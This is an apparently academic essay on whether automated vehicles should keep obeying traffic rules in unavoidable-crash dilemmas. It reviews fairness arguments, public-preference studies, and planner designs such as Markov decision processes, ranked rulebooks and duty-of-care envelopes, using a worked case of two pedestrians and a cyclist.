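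A variation without the cyclist separates continued compliance from the protection of uninvolved people. Three friends run into the road together. Two are in the car's lane, the third has just crossed the centre line, and nobody is coming the other way. All three are involved, so the rule about uninvolved road users no longer forbids crossing the line to hit one person instead of two, but continued compliance still does. Braking now seems much less obviously right. This suggests that a good part of its appeal in the original case comes from the cyclist's innocence rather than from the rule against crossing the line.

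The code may still be worth following in practice, as a rough guide to who is uninvolved. A car can detect lane markings fairly reliably, but it is much harder to judge in a fifth of a second who is involved. This defence is more modest than the one in the numbered argument, and it would no longer hold if cars became good at judging involvement directly.

### The pedestrians can complain too

If the car brakes, the pedestrians get hurt, and they can question the fairness of that just as the cyclist could have questioned being hit. Continuing to obey the traffic rules determines who gets hurt as surely as a program that decides by the number of people at risk, and it may seem to change only who objects.

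The best reply is that the pedestrians and the cyclist would have different complaints. The pedestrians can object that the rule is unfair, perhaps because traffic codes have long put too much of the burden on people on foot. If the car had hit the cyclist, she could object that it harmed her by breaking a rule she had followed. The pedestrians can't complain about a broken rule unless the car was going too fast. This weakens their position, but only to the extent that the rule is fair to them. If they were crossing there because the nearest crosswalk was a mile away, they would have a fairly good complaint, though mainly against the city.

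### A code written for other purposes

Lane rules are meant to prevent collisions, and once a collision is unavoidable, they have failed to do so. Nobody drafted them to decide who should be injured when someone must be, so it is unclear why a vehicle should use them for that.

Goodall made a broader version of this point, arguing that cars need moral algorithms because laws are not comprehensive or specific enough to cover every emergency. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply that judges often have to apply the law to situations nobody foresaw, and that they reason legally when they do. A gap in the law does not by itself make the question one for ethics. This is right, but a judge who fills a gap may well decide that a rule does not apply. The reply therefore supports traffic law as a whole better than it supports strict obedience to the written code.

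It helps to ask what a particular rule protects. The centre line exists partly so that people on one side need not fear traffic from the other. The line still serves that purpose for the cyclist, who is in no danger until the car crosses it.

Bus lane rules are different because they exist mainly to keep buses moving. Suppose the car can either hit the two pedestrians or steer into an empty bus lane and scrape an unoccupied parked van. Nobody here relied on the bus lane rule for their safety, and breaking it would injure no one. If the car kept obeying the rule, it would hit the pedestrians, which is plainly wrong. The objection therefore succeeds against continued compliance as Evans and colleagues state it, but not against a narrower rule under which the car may not break a provision that protects the person it would hit.

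### When the code allows everything or nothing

A lane is often about 3.5 m wide and a car about 1.8 m, so if the two pedestrians are standing apart, the car may have room to steer within its lane and hit only one of them. The code allows the car to hit either one, or both, and gives no basis for choosing.

At other times the code forbids every option. Suppose the brakes fail as the car approaches a red light with people on the crossing. Going straight would run the light, and swerving would take the car onto the sidewalk or into the oncoming lane. Everyone it could hit is uninvolved, so the restriction protecting uninvolved people also rules out every option. Evans and colleagues don't say what a car should do in this position.

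The natural reply is that the code was only meant to narrow the options. The car compares the expected harm of the manoeuvres that comply with it, or of all manoeuvres if none complies. This is sensible, but in these cases the car needs a second rule for distributing harm, and the person it injures had no notice of that rule. That person can then make the same complaint that continued compliance was supposed to prevent.

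### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the phrase "rule worship" for keeping to a rule when breaking it would do more good. The charge of rule worship is not very strong when the choice is between two pedestrians and one cyclist, because it is unclear which outcome is worse. But suppose ten schoolchildren have run into the lane, and the car is going fast enough to kill most of them. Under continued compliance, the car must still stay on its own side of the road. It is difficult to believe that the cyclist's claim to her lane outweighs that many deaths.

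Defenders can reply that the rule governs a whole fleet over many years, and that its benefits depend on cars following it. A car may also be wrong about what it sees, for example by counting ten children where there are four or missing a second cyclist behind the first. Exceptions also tend to multiply. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate automated vehicles. One warned that once developers start writing "unless there is this, this, this, and this", they soon find they can't list every exception.

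These are good reasons to have few exceptions and to keep them simple, but they don't rule out exceptions altogether. A single exception for cases where breaking the rule would clearly prevent many deaths is not an endless list, and a rule based on the duty of care would have room for it. Fairness also doesn't require the cyclist's claim to be absolute. She can reasonably demand that a car stay out of her lane when the choice is close, but it is much less reasonable to demand that it stay out no matter how much harm this causes other people.

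### What people judge fair

The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that had collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories by 2018. In one scenario, described by Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues, a car's brakes fail, and it can either carry on and kill two men, a girl and a boy crossing on a red signal, or swerve and kill three elderly people and a man crossing on green. Across many such scenarios, respondents tended to spare people crossing lawfully.

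This shows that people care whether the *victims* obeyed the law, whereas continued compliance concerns whether the *car* does. In the worked case the two considerations agree, because the pedestrians broke a rule and so would the car if it swerved. They conflict if the pedestrians are on a crosswalk and the person in the other lane is jaywalking, because the car would have to cross the centre line illegally to spare the lawful pedestrians. The experiment also tends to confound the two. Pedestrians normally have a green signal only when cars have a red one, so a car that hits the lawful group is also running a light.

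People's preference for sparing those who obey the law can give way when more lives are at stake. In one experiment in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* (2022), a car could either go straight and hit people who had suddenly entered the road illegally, or swerve into a law-abiding pedestrian at the roadside. Participants rated going straight as more moral when one person had entered the road, but swerving as more moral when ten had. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues likewise found in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018) that people were willing to swerve onto a sidewalk if this saved more lives. Both results suggest that the public does not want an absolute rule protecting uninvolved people.

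*Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers recruited 89 people, mostly students, at a Dutch university and kept the data from 87. Each participant read 24 descriptions of unavoidable dilemmas and chose one of two actions for the car, or no action. The options varied in six respects, including how badly someone was hurt, how responsible the victim was and whether the car's own action was legal. The worst violations included driving on the wrong side of the road to get round an obstacle, which is close to the swerve in the worked case.

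Gros and colleagues fitted a standard choice model, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from an option's score. When the harm was serious, a severe violation subtracted 1.87. The odds of choosing one option over another are *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so if two options are otherwise identical, the model predicts that people will prefer the lawful one by about *e*^1.87 ≈ 6.5 to 1.

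Another comparison gives reason to doubt this apparently strong support for continued compliance. The scores for a severe injury and a death were 0.45 and −0.70, a difference of only 1.15. Taken at face value, the scores imply that people would prefer, by about *e*^0.72 ≈ 2 to 1, that the car kill someone lawfully rather than severely injure someone by driving on the wrong side. Few people are likely to hold this view on reflection. Minor violations also scored worse than moderate ones (−1.71 against −1.24), though the difference is within the margin of error. Perhaps participants who had to weigh six features in a written description simply counted "illegal" against an option.

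The experiment also did not ask participants to choose between serious and minor harm, because Gros and colleagues expected them to avoid serious harm whatever else was at stake. Their final model builds in that assumption and uses legality only when both options fall in the same band of harm. The number of victims was not one of the six features. The study therefore supports using the law to choose between roughly equal harms, but provides no evidence on whether the car should obey the code when that would hurt more people.

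People do not seem to object to swerving itself. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (2025), a laboratory study that used Moral Machine dilemmas, 34 participants chose to stay in lane slightly more often than to swerve, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). Their preference for saving more lives was far stronger. Legal boundaries may matter more than swerving does. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Goodness behind a wheel* that in virtual-reality studies, features such as sidewalks and crosswalks can change people's willingness to sacrifice a life.

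Experts are divided as well. Milford and colleagues gave their 46 interviewees two cases in which someone had to die. In one, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Ten of the experts considered obeying the rules paramount, while 17 appealed to the number of lives saved. One of the ten would keep the car on the road even if several passengers died, because the "pedestrian has nothing to do with it". Another refused to program a car to cross a double yellow line to hit someone. A third expert thought the concept of jaywalking unethical, because it takes public space away from people.

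The interviewers then tested these opinions by changing the details, for example by adding passengers or moving a pedestrian to the wrong side of the road. Thirteen experts kept their answers to both cases and eight changed both. Most of the others changed one answer or wavered. These proportions are weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because the experts came mainly from Western countries and the researchers chose them for their experience and through referrals. The experts' reasons are more informative, though several of the rule-followers cited both respect for the code and concern for the uninvolved pedestrian, and their answers do not show which mattered more to them.

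In routine driving, experts are much more willing to let a car break the code. Suryana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and six from industry, and showed them a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The car's passenger has an important meeting, a double yellow line forbids overtaking, and the opposite lane is empty. Only one expert, the only one with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake, because following could hold up traffic, make the cyclist uncomfortable or lead other drivers to take more risks. Overall, the experts accepted breaking traffic rules in some circumstances, but not compromising safety. One described stopping at a red light with no hazard in sight as a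 sign of integrity, but thought that drivers would find it "stupid" not to overtake when the other lane was empty.

This is some evidence against treating the code as sacred, but not against continuing to comply with it in a crash. The lane was empty, so crossing the line would have taken nothing from anyone. The main questions were also about what the car *would* do, and the experts who said what it *should* do were volunteering an opinion. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a dissertation that builds on these interviews, concludes that the relevant reasons depend on context and do not work as fixed values. If so, the experts' tolerance for crossing into an empty lane is a poor guide to what they would think if a cyclist were in it.

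Studies of human drivers also give the code a moderate role. In *Morality on the road* (2025), professional philosophers judged everyday driving more acceptable when the driver obeyed the traffic rules. Cecchini and colleagues tested the same idea on 457 ethicists and a separate group of laypeople, varying the driver's character, the legality of the manoeuvre and whether there was a collision. Character had a strong and consistent effect, while the effect of obeying the rules was less robust. It isn't clear what would count as character in a car. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (2019) found that people judged the two much alike in dilemmas, and inferred that people expect both to follow the same regulations. This inference goes beyond the finding, since people could judge them alike for other reasons, such as wanting both to minimize harm.

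None of this can settle what cars ought to do. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues point out that a majority can be wrong about a moral question, and they want legislators to treat surveys as information about their community, not as instructions. Participants in most of the experiments also judge a single crash, whereas a developer has to choose a policy. That difference seems to matter, since Héder observes that people change their minds when they hear how others could exploit a swerving car. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues recommend consensus conferences, in which citizens question experts and deliberate before they answer. Such a group could consider both the cyclist's reliance on her lane and the ten schoolchildren, and say how many people would have to be in danger before a car should cross the line.

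## Building the rule into the vehicle's choice of manoeuvre

To program a car to keep obeying traffic rules in a dilemma, an engineer has to turn that requirement into calculations the car can finish before the collision. The research group that proposed the rule has done part of this work. Its planner first appeared in a simulation study by de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*. Evans and colleagues revised it in the 2023 chapter and added the requirement to keep following the traffic code in a dilemma.

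### Planning in ordinary traffic

The planner is a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions whose results are uncertain. Each *state* consists of the car's position, direction, speed and steering angle. In each state the car has 15 possible actions, which combine slowing down, holding its speed or speeding up with one of five steering rates. An action has its intended effect with a probability of 0.8. Otherwise the car ends up where one of the two neighbouring steering rates would have taken it, with a probability of 0.1 for each.

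A reward function scores every step. The planner values a state by the best action available in it, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the states that may follow:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)]

Here *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state *s′*, *P* is the probability of reaching *s′*, and *γ* is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The planner repeats the calculation until the values converge, then picks the action with the highest value in each state.

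The reward depends partly on how well the car keeps to its route and schedule. The planner subtracts a penalty when the car gets too close to another road user, and further penalties when it speeds, enters the opposite lane or drives on the sidewalk. Those last three penalties are the only traffic rules in the simulation. Because breaking a rule only lowers the reward, the car can cross the centre line to get round a pedestrian if the other lane looks clear.

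In the 2023 version, the planner penalises violations of the traffic code in ordinary driving but rules them out entirely in a dilemma. The fairness argument supports this difference, because crossing into an empty lane to avoid a collision hurts nobody, whereas crossing in a dilemma moves the injury to someone else. But the vehicle's behaviour then depends heavily on when the planner classifies a situation as a dilemma.

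### Detecting a dilemma

The planner detects a dilemma when every available action leads to a collision. It represents vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares, and counts any overlap between them as a collision. If a state leads to a later one in which a collision is unavoidable, the planner treats the earlier state as critical too and assigns the predicted harm to it. In a dilemma, it ignores the route and schedule and compares only the harm each action would do.

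The planner plans two seconds ahead in steps of half a second. At 50 km/h the car in the worked case would travel 27.8 m in two seconds, so the pedestrians 12 m ahead are within range. The half-second steps are more of a problem, because the car covers 6.9 m, more than half the distance to the pedestrians, before the planner can change its action.

### Measuring harm

The planner measures the harm to a person by how much the collision changes their velocity, multiplied by a factor for physical vulnerability:

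*h* = *c* × |*v_f* − *v_i*|

where *v_i* is the person's velocity just before the impact, *v_f* is their velocity just after it, and *c* is the vulnerability factor. When two cars collide, the planner assumes that they move together afterwards and finds *v_f* from the conservation of momentum, so the lighter car changes speed more. In the simulation, the automated car weighs 2,185 kg with its passenger and the oncoming car weighs 1,145 kg. The people in the oncoming car therefore suffer 2,185 / 1,145 ≈ 1.9 times as much harm. When a car hits a pedestrian, the planner assumes that the pedestrian takes on the car's velocity and that the car does not slow down at all.

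Evans and colleagues (2020) calculate the vulnerability factor as *c* = 1 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of severe injury at that change in velocity. The factor is 1.1 when *p* is 10%, 2 when it is 50% and 10 when it is 90%. They call it a constant, but it rises with speed, so harm grows much faster than the change in velocity. De Moura and colleagues set it to 1 in the simulation because the speeds were too low for the published fatality curves to distinguish between road users.

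The same value is good enough for the worked case. If the car brakes and hits the pedestrians, each one's velocity changes by about 6.7 m/s. The cyclist is riding towards the car at 5 m/s, so if the car crosses the line and hits her at the same speed, her velocity changes by about 11.7 m/s. The 2020 papers have no separate figures for cyclists, so this treats her as a pedestrian. Expected harm is the change in velocity multiplied by the probability of impact. With an 80% chance of impact, it is 5.4 for each pedestrian if the car brakes and 9.4 for the cyclist if it crosses the line.

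### The order of choice

The 2023 method turns the three restrictions that Evans and colleagues drew from Rawls into successive steps. In the worked case, the first step, which removes unlawful manoeuvres, rules out crossing the line. The second, which protects uninvolved road users, would have ruled it out anyway because of the cyclist. Only braking is left, so the third step, which minimizes the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger threshold, does not affect the choice.

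The third step matters when the car has several lawful options, and it can then give strange results. Suppose again that the pedestrians are standing apart and the car could steer within its lane to hit only one of them. It would hit that person at 7.0 m/s, compared with 6.7 m/s if it hit both, because steering uses some of the tyres' grip. The rule makes the car hit both people, because the largest harm to any one person is then slightly lower and 6.7 m/s is just under the threshold for severe injury.

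The 2020 version of this policy used no danger threshold. It first found the action that spread expected harm most equally, as measured by standard deviation. It then looked for an action that reduced the largest harm without leaving anyone else worse off than under the most equal action. A threshold is easier to explain, but Evans and colleagues admit that setting one requires detailed crash data, which are mostly in private databases.

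### Valences and moral profiles

The valences that weight people's claims come from Ethical Valence Theory, the group's theory behind the planner. An example in the 2020 paper ranks road users in six classes, from highest to lowest priority: pedestrians under 18, pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. Evans and colleagues based the ranking on surveys of whom people in Western societies would rather spare. They acknowledge that the German ethics code forbids distinctions by age, which would leave little more than the type of road user to rank by. Even features that seem relevant can create bad incentives. Goodall pointed out that if cars are programmed to hit motorcyclists with helmets rather than those without, because they are less likely to die, riders have a reason not to wear one.

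A *moral profile* then determines how the car weighs its passengers' safety against everyone else's. Under "risk-averse altruism", it protects the highest-ranked road user unless this would put its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this would put a higher-ranked road user at severe risk.

The names are misleading, as an example in the same paper shows. A car travelling at 15 m/s must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. Hitting the wall would severely injure the passengers, so the altruistic car hits the pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s, neither the wall nor the impact with the pedestrian passes the threshold for severe injury, and the altruistic car hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian. If the car had to drive over a sidewalk to reach the wall, obeying traffic rules would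 rule out the wall at either speed. If entering the oncoming lane was also unlawful, the car would then hit the young pedestrian under both profiles.

In the 2023 version, valences become numerical weights. They multiply expected harm in a dilemma and the costs of proximity and collision in ordinary driving, so the car keeps further away from people with stronger claims. Evans and colleagues suggest agreeing on the right answers to some standard cases and then finding weights that produce them. That is reasonable, but weights set this way cannot justify the answers in those cases.

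### Adding up harm or evening it out

The group also offers two policies that do not require the car to follow the code. The utilitarian policy picks the action with the lowest total expected harm, optionally weighted by valence. In the worked case, leaving out the probability of impact, braking scores 6.7 + 6.7 = 13.4 and crossing the line scores 11.7, so the car crosses the line and hits the cyclist.

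Small changes in the assumptions could alter this result. A swerving car brakes less well, and if it reached the cyclist 1.7 m/s faster than assumed, the totals would be equal. Giving the cyclist a valence of 1.15, with 1 for each pedestrian, would also change the answer.

The egalitarian policy is meant to avoid concentrating harm on one person. It multiplies each person's expected harm by the square of its distance from the average, then adds up the results. For the three people outside the car, braking scores about 67 and crossing the line about 712, so the car brakes. The formula's serious flaw is that the total is zero whenever an action injures everyone equally, however bad the injuries are. A car using it would therefore give three people equally severe injuries rather than bruise one of them.

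### What happened in the simulation

De Moura and colleagues tested the three policies on a case much like that of the pedestrians and the cyclist. Two pedestrians stepped into the road, and the automated car moved into the opposite lane to avoid them. The researchers then forced a dilemma by moving an oncoming car directly in front of it in a single time step. The automated car could hit the oncoming car, the pedestrians or a barrier on the far side of the sidewalk.

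Under all three policies, the car steers as sharply as it can away from the oncoming car and hits a pedestrian. The policies differ in how the car controls its speed. The middle columns give the expected harm to each road user from the chosen action.

| Policy | Change of speed | Automated car | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Oncoming car | Speed at impact with pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
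| Contractarian | Holds speed | 0.38 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 0.73 | 4.0 m/s |
| Utilitarian | Slows at 1 m/s² | 0.36 | 3.90 | 0 | 0.69 | 3.1 m/s |
| Egalitarian | Speeds up at 1 m/s² | 0.43 | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.82 | 4.5 m/s |

The egalitarian car speeds up and is expected to hit both pedestrians, which is the kind of result its formula encourages. More surprisingly, every road user fares better under the utilitarian action than under the contractarian one, although the contractarian policy is supposed to protect the worst-off person.

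From the same starting state, slowing down while steering away has an expected harm for the oncoming car of 6.94 in the contractarian calculation and 0.69 in the utilitarian one. The difference seems to have a technical cause, because the planner passes harm back from later steps, and what happens in those steps probably depends on the policy. The simulation is therefore poor evidence about which policy is better for pedestrians. De Moura and colleagues do not recommend any of the policies.

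Two simplifications also affect the results. Each road user counts once, so the utilitarian policy gives a car with five people in it the same weight as a car with one. The hardest braking in the published results is 1 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 4 m/s needs 8 m to stop, compared with 1 m at the 8 m/s² used in the worked case. Real brakes might have let the car stop before it reached the pedestrians, though the oncoming car could still have hit it.

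### When the car is already in the wrong lane

None of the three policies required the car to keep obeying traffic rules. The 2020 contractarian policy consists only of the fairness calculation, and the 2023 chapter describes the compliance filter but doesn't report a test of it. The simulated case would have been a hard test because the car is already in the opposite lane when the dilemma begins.

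Applied literally, the filter may remove every action. At 4 m/s the car moves only 2 m in a half-second step, which is probably too little to get back into its own lane, so any action would leave it breaking the rule for at least one more step.

A looser filter could forbid only new violations. The car could then stay in the opposite lane and brake, but the second step would remove that option because the car would hit an uninvolved oncoming driver. Or the filter could require the car to end its violation as soon as possible. The car would then steer back into its own lane and hit the pedestrians it had crossed the line to avoid. The barrier would be unavailable under any of these versions, because the car would have to cross the sidewalk to reach it.

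The filter would work better if it acted before the car crossed the line. De Moura and colleagues conclude that the planner needs a way to avoid starting a manoeuvre it cannot finish within the time it plans ahead. A lane rule with the same effect would let the car cross only if it could find a safe way back. In the simulated case, such a rule would probably have kept the car braking behind the pedestrians.

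### Dilemmas of the planner's own making

The planner also created a dilemma that the researchers had not set up. In one test of ordinary driving, the oncoming car started near the 80 m mark on the road. The automated car pulled out to pass the pedestrians without being able to predict how the manoeuvre would end. By the time it detected the dilemma, it could no longer avoid a collision, and it hit the wall beyond the sidewalk. When de Moura and colleagues let the planner look one step further ahead, it found a path without a collision.

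The extra half-second raised the total computing time from 60.1 s to 802.4 s. This is roughly the expected increase, because each additional step multiplies the possible sequences of actions by up to 15. At the same rate, another half-second would raise the total to about three hours. In the worked case, the car hits the pedestrians about 1.1 s after they step out.

In another test, the first pedestrian walked diagonally and the oncoming car started closer. With the longer horizon, the car avoided a collision by speeding up and driving onto the sidewalk. With the shorter horizon, it did not predict the collision, so it stayed off the sidewalk to avoid the penalty for driving there, and crashed. The simulated sidewalk was empty, which a real one might not be. Evans and colleagues' strict ban on driving on the sidewalk would have ruled out this escape.

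Coarse actions can also produce dilemmas. A single steering action carries a faster car further. De Moura and colleagues found that at higher speed one turn to the left could be enough to create a dilemma, which a planner with finer control might have avoided.

These failures matter more for continued compliance than for most rules, because the filter only takes effect once the planner has declared a dilemma. If the planner declares one wrongly, the car loses its permission to cross into an empty lane just when crossing would save someone. Evans and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that a car in a dilemma may not need to look much past the immediate future, especially if doing so slows the decision. That is plausible once a crash is certain, but the car has to look further ahead to establish that. A rule that does not depend on this judgement, such as Héder's proposal in ERCIM News never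 to swerve, avoids much of the problem.

### Filters, costs and ranked lists

Engineers have three main ways to build traffic rules into a planner. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys examples of each.

A filter removes unlawful manoeuvres before the car compares the rest. In one system in the survey, the car looks up the rules that apply to the scene in front of it, and in a no-passing zone it drops the option of changing lanes to overtake. A filter is easy to check, but it excludes trivial violations as strictly as dangerous ones unless designers add exceptions. Another system in the survey combines the rule "do not cross a solid line" with a layer that permits crossing the line carefully to get round a stalled vehicle. The system then records that an exception applied.

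A penalty discourages violations without forbidding them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a much heavier penalty than the one below. The controller looks 3 s ahead and took a median of 28 ms to compute a plan, with a maximum of 104 ms, so the computing times of 2020 no longer prevent looking further ahead. In 150 recorded traffic scenes, it followed safety and regulatory rules about as well as the human drivers had, though it kept to the speed limit somewhat less.

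The penalties bias the controller towards the higher tiers but do not guarantee that those tiers take priority. The penalty grows with the square of the violation. If a safety violation is penalised 1,000 times as heavily as a regulatory violation of the same size, a regulatory violation about 32 times as large carries the same penalty. The controller will accept the safety violation to avoid a regulatory violation larger than that.

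The controller would also be poorly suited to a dilemma, which its designers did not build it to handle. Its collision penalty depends on how far the car intrudes into a safety distance and not on speed, so a gentle impact can incur the same penalty as a fatal one. All the rules in a tier share one penalty at each moment, and the worst violation determines its size. Once the car is certain to hit one pedestrian, hitting a second at the same moment may therefore add nothing to the penalty.

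A planner that uses a ranked list of rules compares manoeuvres on the most important rule first and considers the next rule only to break a tie. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. The list puts avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The violation scores, in that order, are (0, 1, 1) for a path that overtakes and returns to the lane quickly, (0, 5, 0) for one that stays behind the obstacle and (1, 4, 0) for one that collides. The collision rules out the third path, and the planner chooses the first over the second because it makes more progress.

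Halder and colleagues turn each list into a single number by giving every rule its own block of binary digits. The three paths score 5, 20 and 48. The method works like a weighted penalty, with weights so far apart that no number of violations of lower-ranked rules can outweigh a violation of a higher-ranked one. It requires violations to be sorted into a limited number of grades, which also makes the planner less sensitive to tiny differences. Without grades, a difference of 0.001 on the first rule would override any difference on the second.

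Grading harm would not always prevent the strange result in which the car hits both pedestrians at 6.7 m/s instead of one at 7.0 m/s. If the boundary between two grades is the severe-injury threshold of 6.94 m/s, the two speeds still fall into different grades.

The list in this example would work badly in a dilemma because a collision scores 1 however severe it is. When every path ends in a collision, all the paths tie on the first rule and the planner picks the one that makes the most progress. As a safeguard in ordinary use, Halder and colleagues say that a person or an automated checker should approve any deliberate violation. If neither does, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision, but no such manoeuvre exists in a dilemma.

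### Continued compliance as a ranked list

A better list can express continued compliance. Suppose its entries record, in this order, whether the car hurts anyone, whether it breaks the traffic code, and the greatest harm to any one person. The first two entries are 0 for no and 1 for yes, and the third is a change of velocity in m/s.

| Situation | Brake in lane | Cross the line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
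| Cyclist in the other lane | (1, 0, 6.7) | (1, 1, 11.7) | Brake |
| Other lane empty | (1, 0, 6.7) | (0, 1, 0) | Cross |

The planner no longer needs a separate test for a dilemma. If some path hurts nobody, the car takes such a path, breaking the traffic code if necessary. If every path hurts someone, the paths tie on the first entry in the list, and the car takes one that obeys the code. If every path also breaks the code, as can happen when the car is already in the wrong lane, the car takes the path that does the least harm. The list therefore always produces a manoeuvre. The car can still take the wrong path if the planner misses a better one, but that no longer changes the rules the car follows.

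The first entry covers only collisions that hurt people, so the car in the bus lane example scrapes the unoccupied van rather than hitting the two pedestrians. If the entry covered all collisions, the car would hit the pedestrians, because both options involve a collision and only scraping the van breaks a traffic rule.

The hard question is whether the traffic code should rank above the amount of harm. In 2019, Censi and colleagues introduced *rulebooks*, a more flexible form of ranked list. As Manas and colleagues describe it, Censi and colleagues' hierarchy places ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and traffic law above local driving customs. A car with that ranking would use the code only to choose between options that were equally good ethically. Gros and colleagues' model of public preferences has much the same structure, because legality matters only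 when two options fall in the same band of harm.

Rulebooks can also leave two rules unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines one manoeuvre as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. A designer who thought the pedestrians' claims could not be ranked against the cyclist's could leave them unranked. The rulebook might then approve both braking and crossing the line, and the car would still need a way to choose between them.

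Wongpiromsarn mainly adds a risk measure and a tolerance for each rule. The example simplifies an incident in Romania, where a Tesla steered round someone who had fallen in its path, entered the opposite lane and hit an oncoming car. In the example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a sidewalk 25 m ahead, one of whom might step out. The car can carry on, slow gently, brake to a stop or move 1 m out of its lane.

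Slowing gently has a higher expected harm from a collision than carrying on, because some pedestrians take it as a sign that they can cross. If the designer accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision, the car carries on. If not, the car moves over when the designer tolerates 1 m of deviation from the lane, and otherwise brakes to a stop. The same ranking of rules can therefore produce three different manoeuvres, depending on tolerances that most traffic codes do not specify.

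A tolerance could also make continued compliance less strict. Without one, a car may not put a wheel over the centre line, even if crossing by 20 cm would let it miss one of the pedestrians and still leave the cyclist room. A small tolerance would allow this without allowing the car to drive into the cyclist. It would not help the ten schoolchildren, who can be saved only if the car crosses fully into the cyclist's lane. To save them, the programmer would have to add an entry for very large differences in harm, ranked above the traffic code, and decide how large a difference has to be.

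## Deciding when a rule may be broken to prevent or lessen a crash

A programmer could rank other priorities above the traffic code instead of adding exceptions to it one by one. D'Amato and colleagues, of Ford and Stanford University, propose that an automated car should first keep its duty of care to every road user, then avoid harm, then follow the traffic code. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes, one of the group, explains that the work began because Ford, which has a policy of always following the law, wanted to know whether the policy covered automated driving and whether a car could ever be right to break a traffic rule.

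### Duty of care before the code

D'Amato and colleagues treat driving as a social contract whose terms are found in traffic law as a whole. They hold that a car meeting those terms has done everything ethics requires of it and does not also have to bring about the best overall outcome. Their first principle is that the car may not breach its duty to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.

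The next principle allows the car to set aside a particular traffic rule on four conditions:

1. Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision.
2. The car cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
3. The car predicts that following the code would cause greater harm.
4. Breaking the rule does not breach the duty of care to another road user.

A car could exceed the speed limit on these terms to get clear of an oncoming vehicle, if braking would not help. When no collision is imminent, the car must follow explicit rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may apply it in a way that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable. For example, if the code lets drivers cross into the oncoming side to get round an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise this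 with the regulator.

D'Amato and colleagues simplify the third condition by counting any collision as harm, whatever its severity. The car does not compare a broken leg with a death, or one victim with two. Their moral reason is that people's rights should not depend on such comparisons, and their practical reason is that software cannot reliably predict injuries several seconds ahead. The definition works well when the car can avoid a collision, but less well when it can only reduce the severity.

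### Three envelopes around the car

D'Amato and colleagues make the duty of care measurable for a planner by surrounding the car with three nested zones, which they call envelopes. The outermost is for ride comfort. If another road user enters it, the car may have to brake or steer in a way passengers dislike. The duty of care envelope comes next and marks the smallest distance that still counts as taking reasonable care. It varies with speed, weather, road surface and whether the other party is a vehicle or a pedestrian. The innermost, the collision envelope, lies at the bodywork or slightly outside it to allow for sensor error. The car may consider breaking a rule only if it predicts that something will enter the collision envelope.

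Whoever or whatever the car is about to hit is the *imminent hazard*. The planner then looks for a manoeuvre that meets the first of these descriptions, and moves down the list only if it finds none:

1. The car avoids the collision, keeps its duty of care distance from everyone and obeys the code.
2. It avoids the collision and obeys the code, but comes closer than that distance to the imminent hazard.
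3. It avoids the collision by breaking the code. It brings nobody else inside the duty of care envelope, and by the end it is either obeying the code again or in a safe state.
4. It cannot avoid the collision, so it brakes and steers as hard as it can to lessen it. It still brings nobody else inside the envelope, and it ends in a safe state.

The third step would have required de Moura and colleagues' simulated car to find a way back before it pulled out to pass the pedestrians.

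D'Amato and colleagues leave the size of the duty of care envelope to developers, and that size can determine who gets hurt. Suppose the cyclist in the worked case is riding 2.5 m from the centre line, and the car could avoid hitting one of the two pedestrians by crossing the line by 20 cm. Allowing 30 cm for half the width of her handlebars, the car would pass 2 m from her. It could do this with an envelope of 1.5 m but not with one of 2.5 m. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overcautious envelope can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres.

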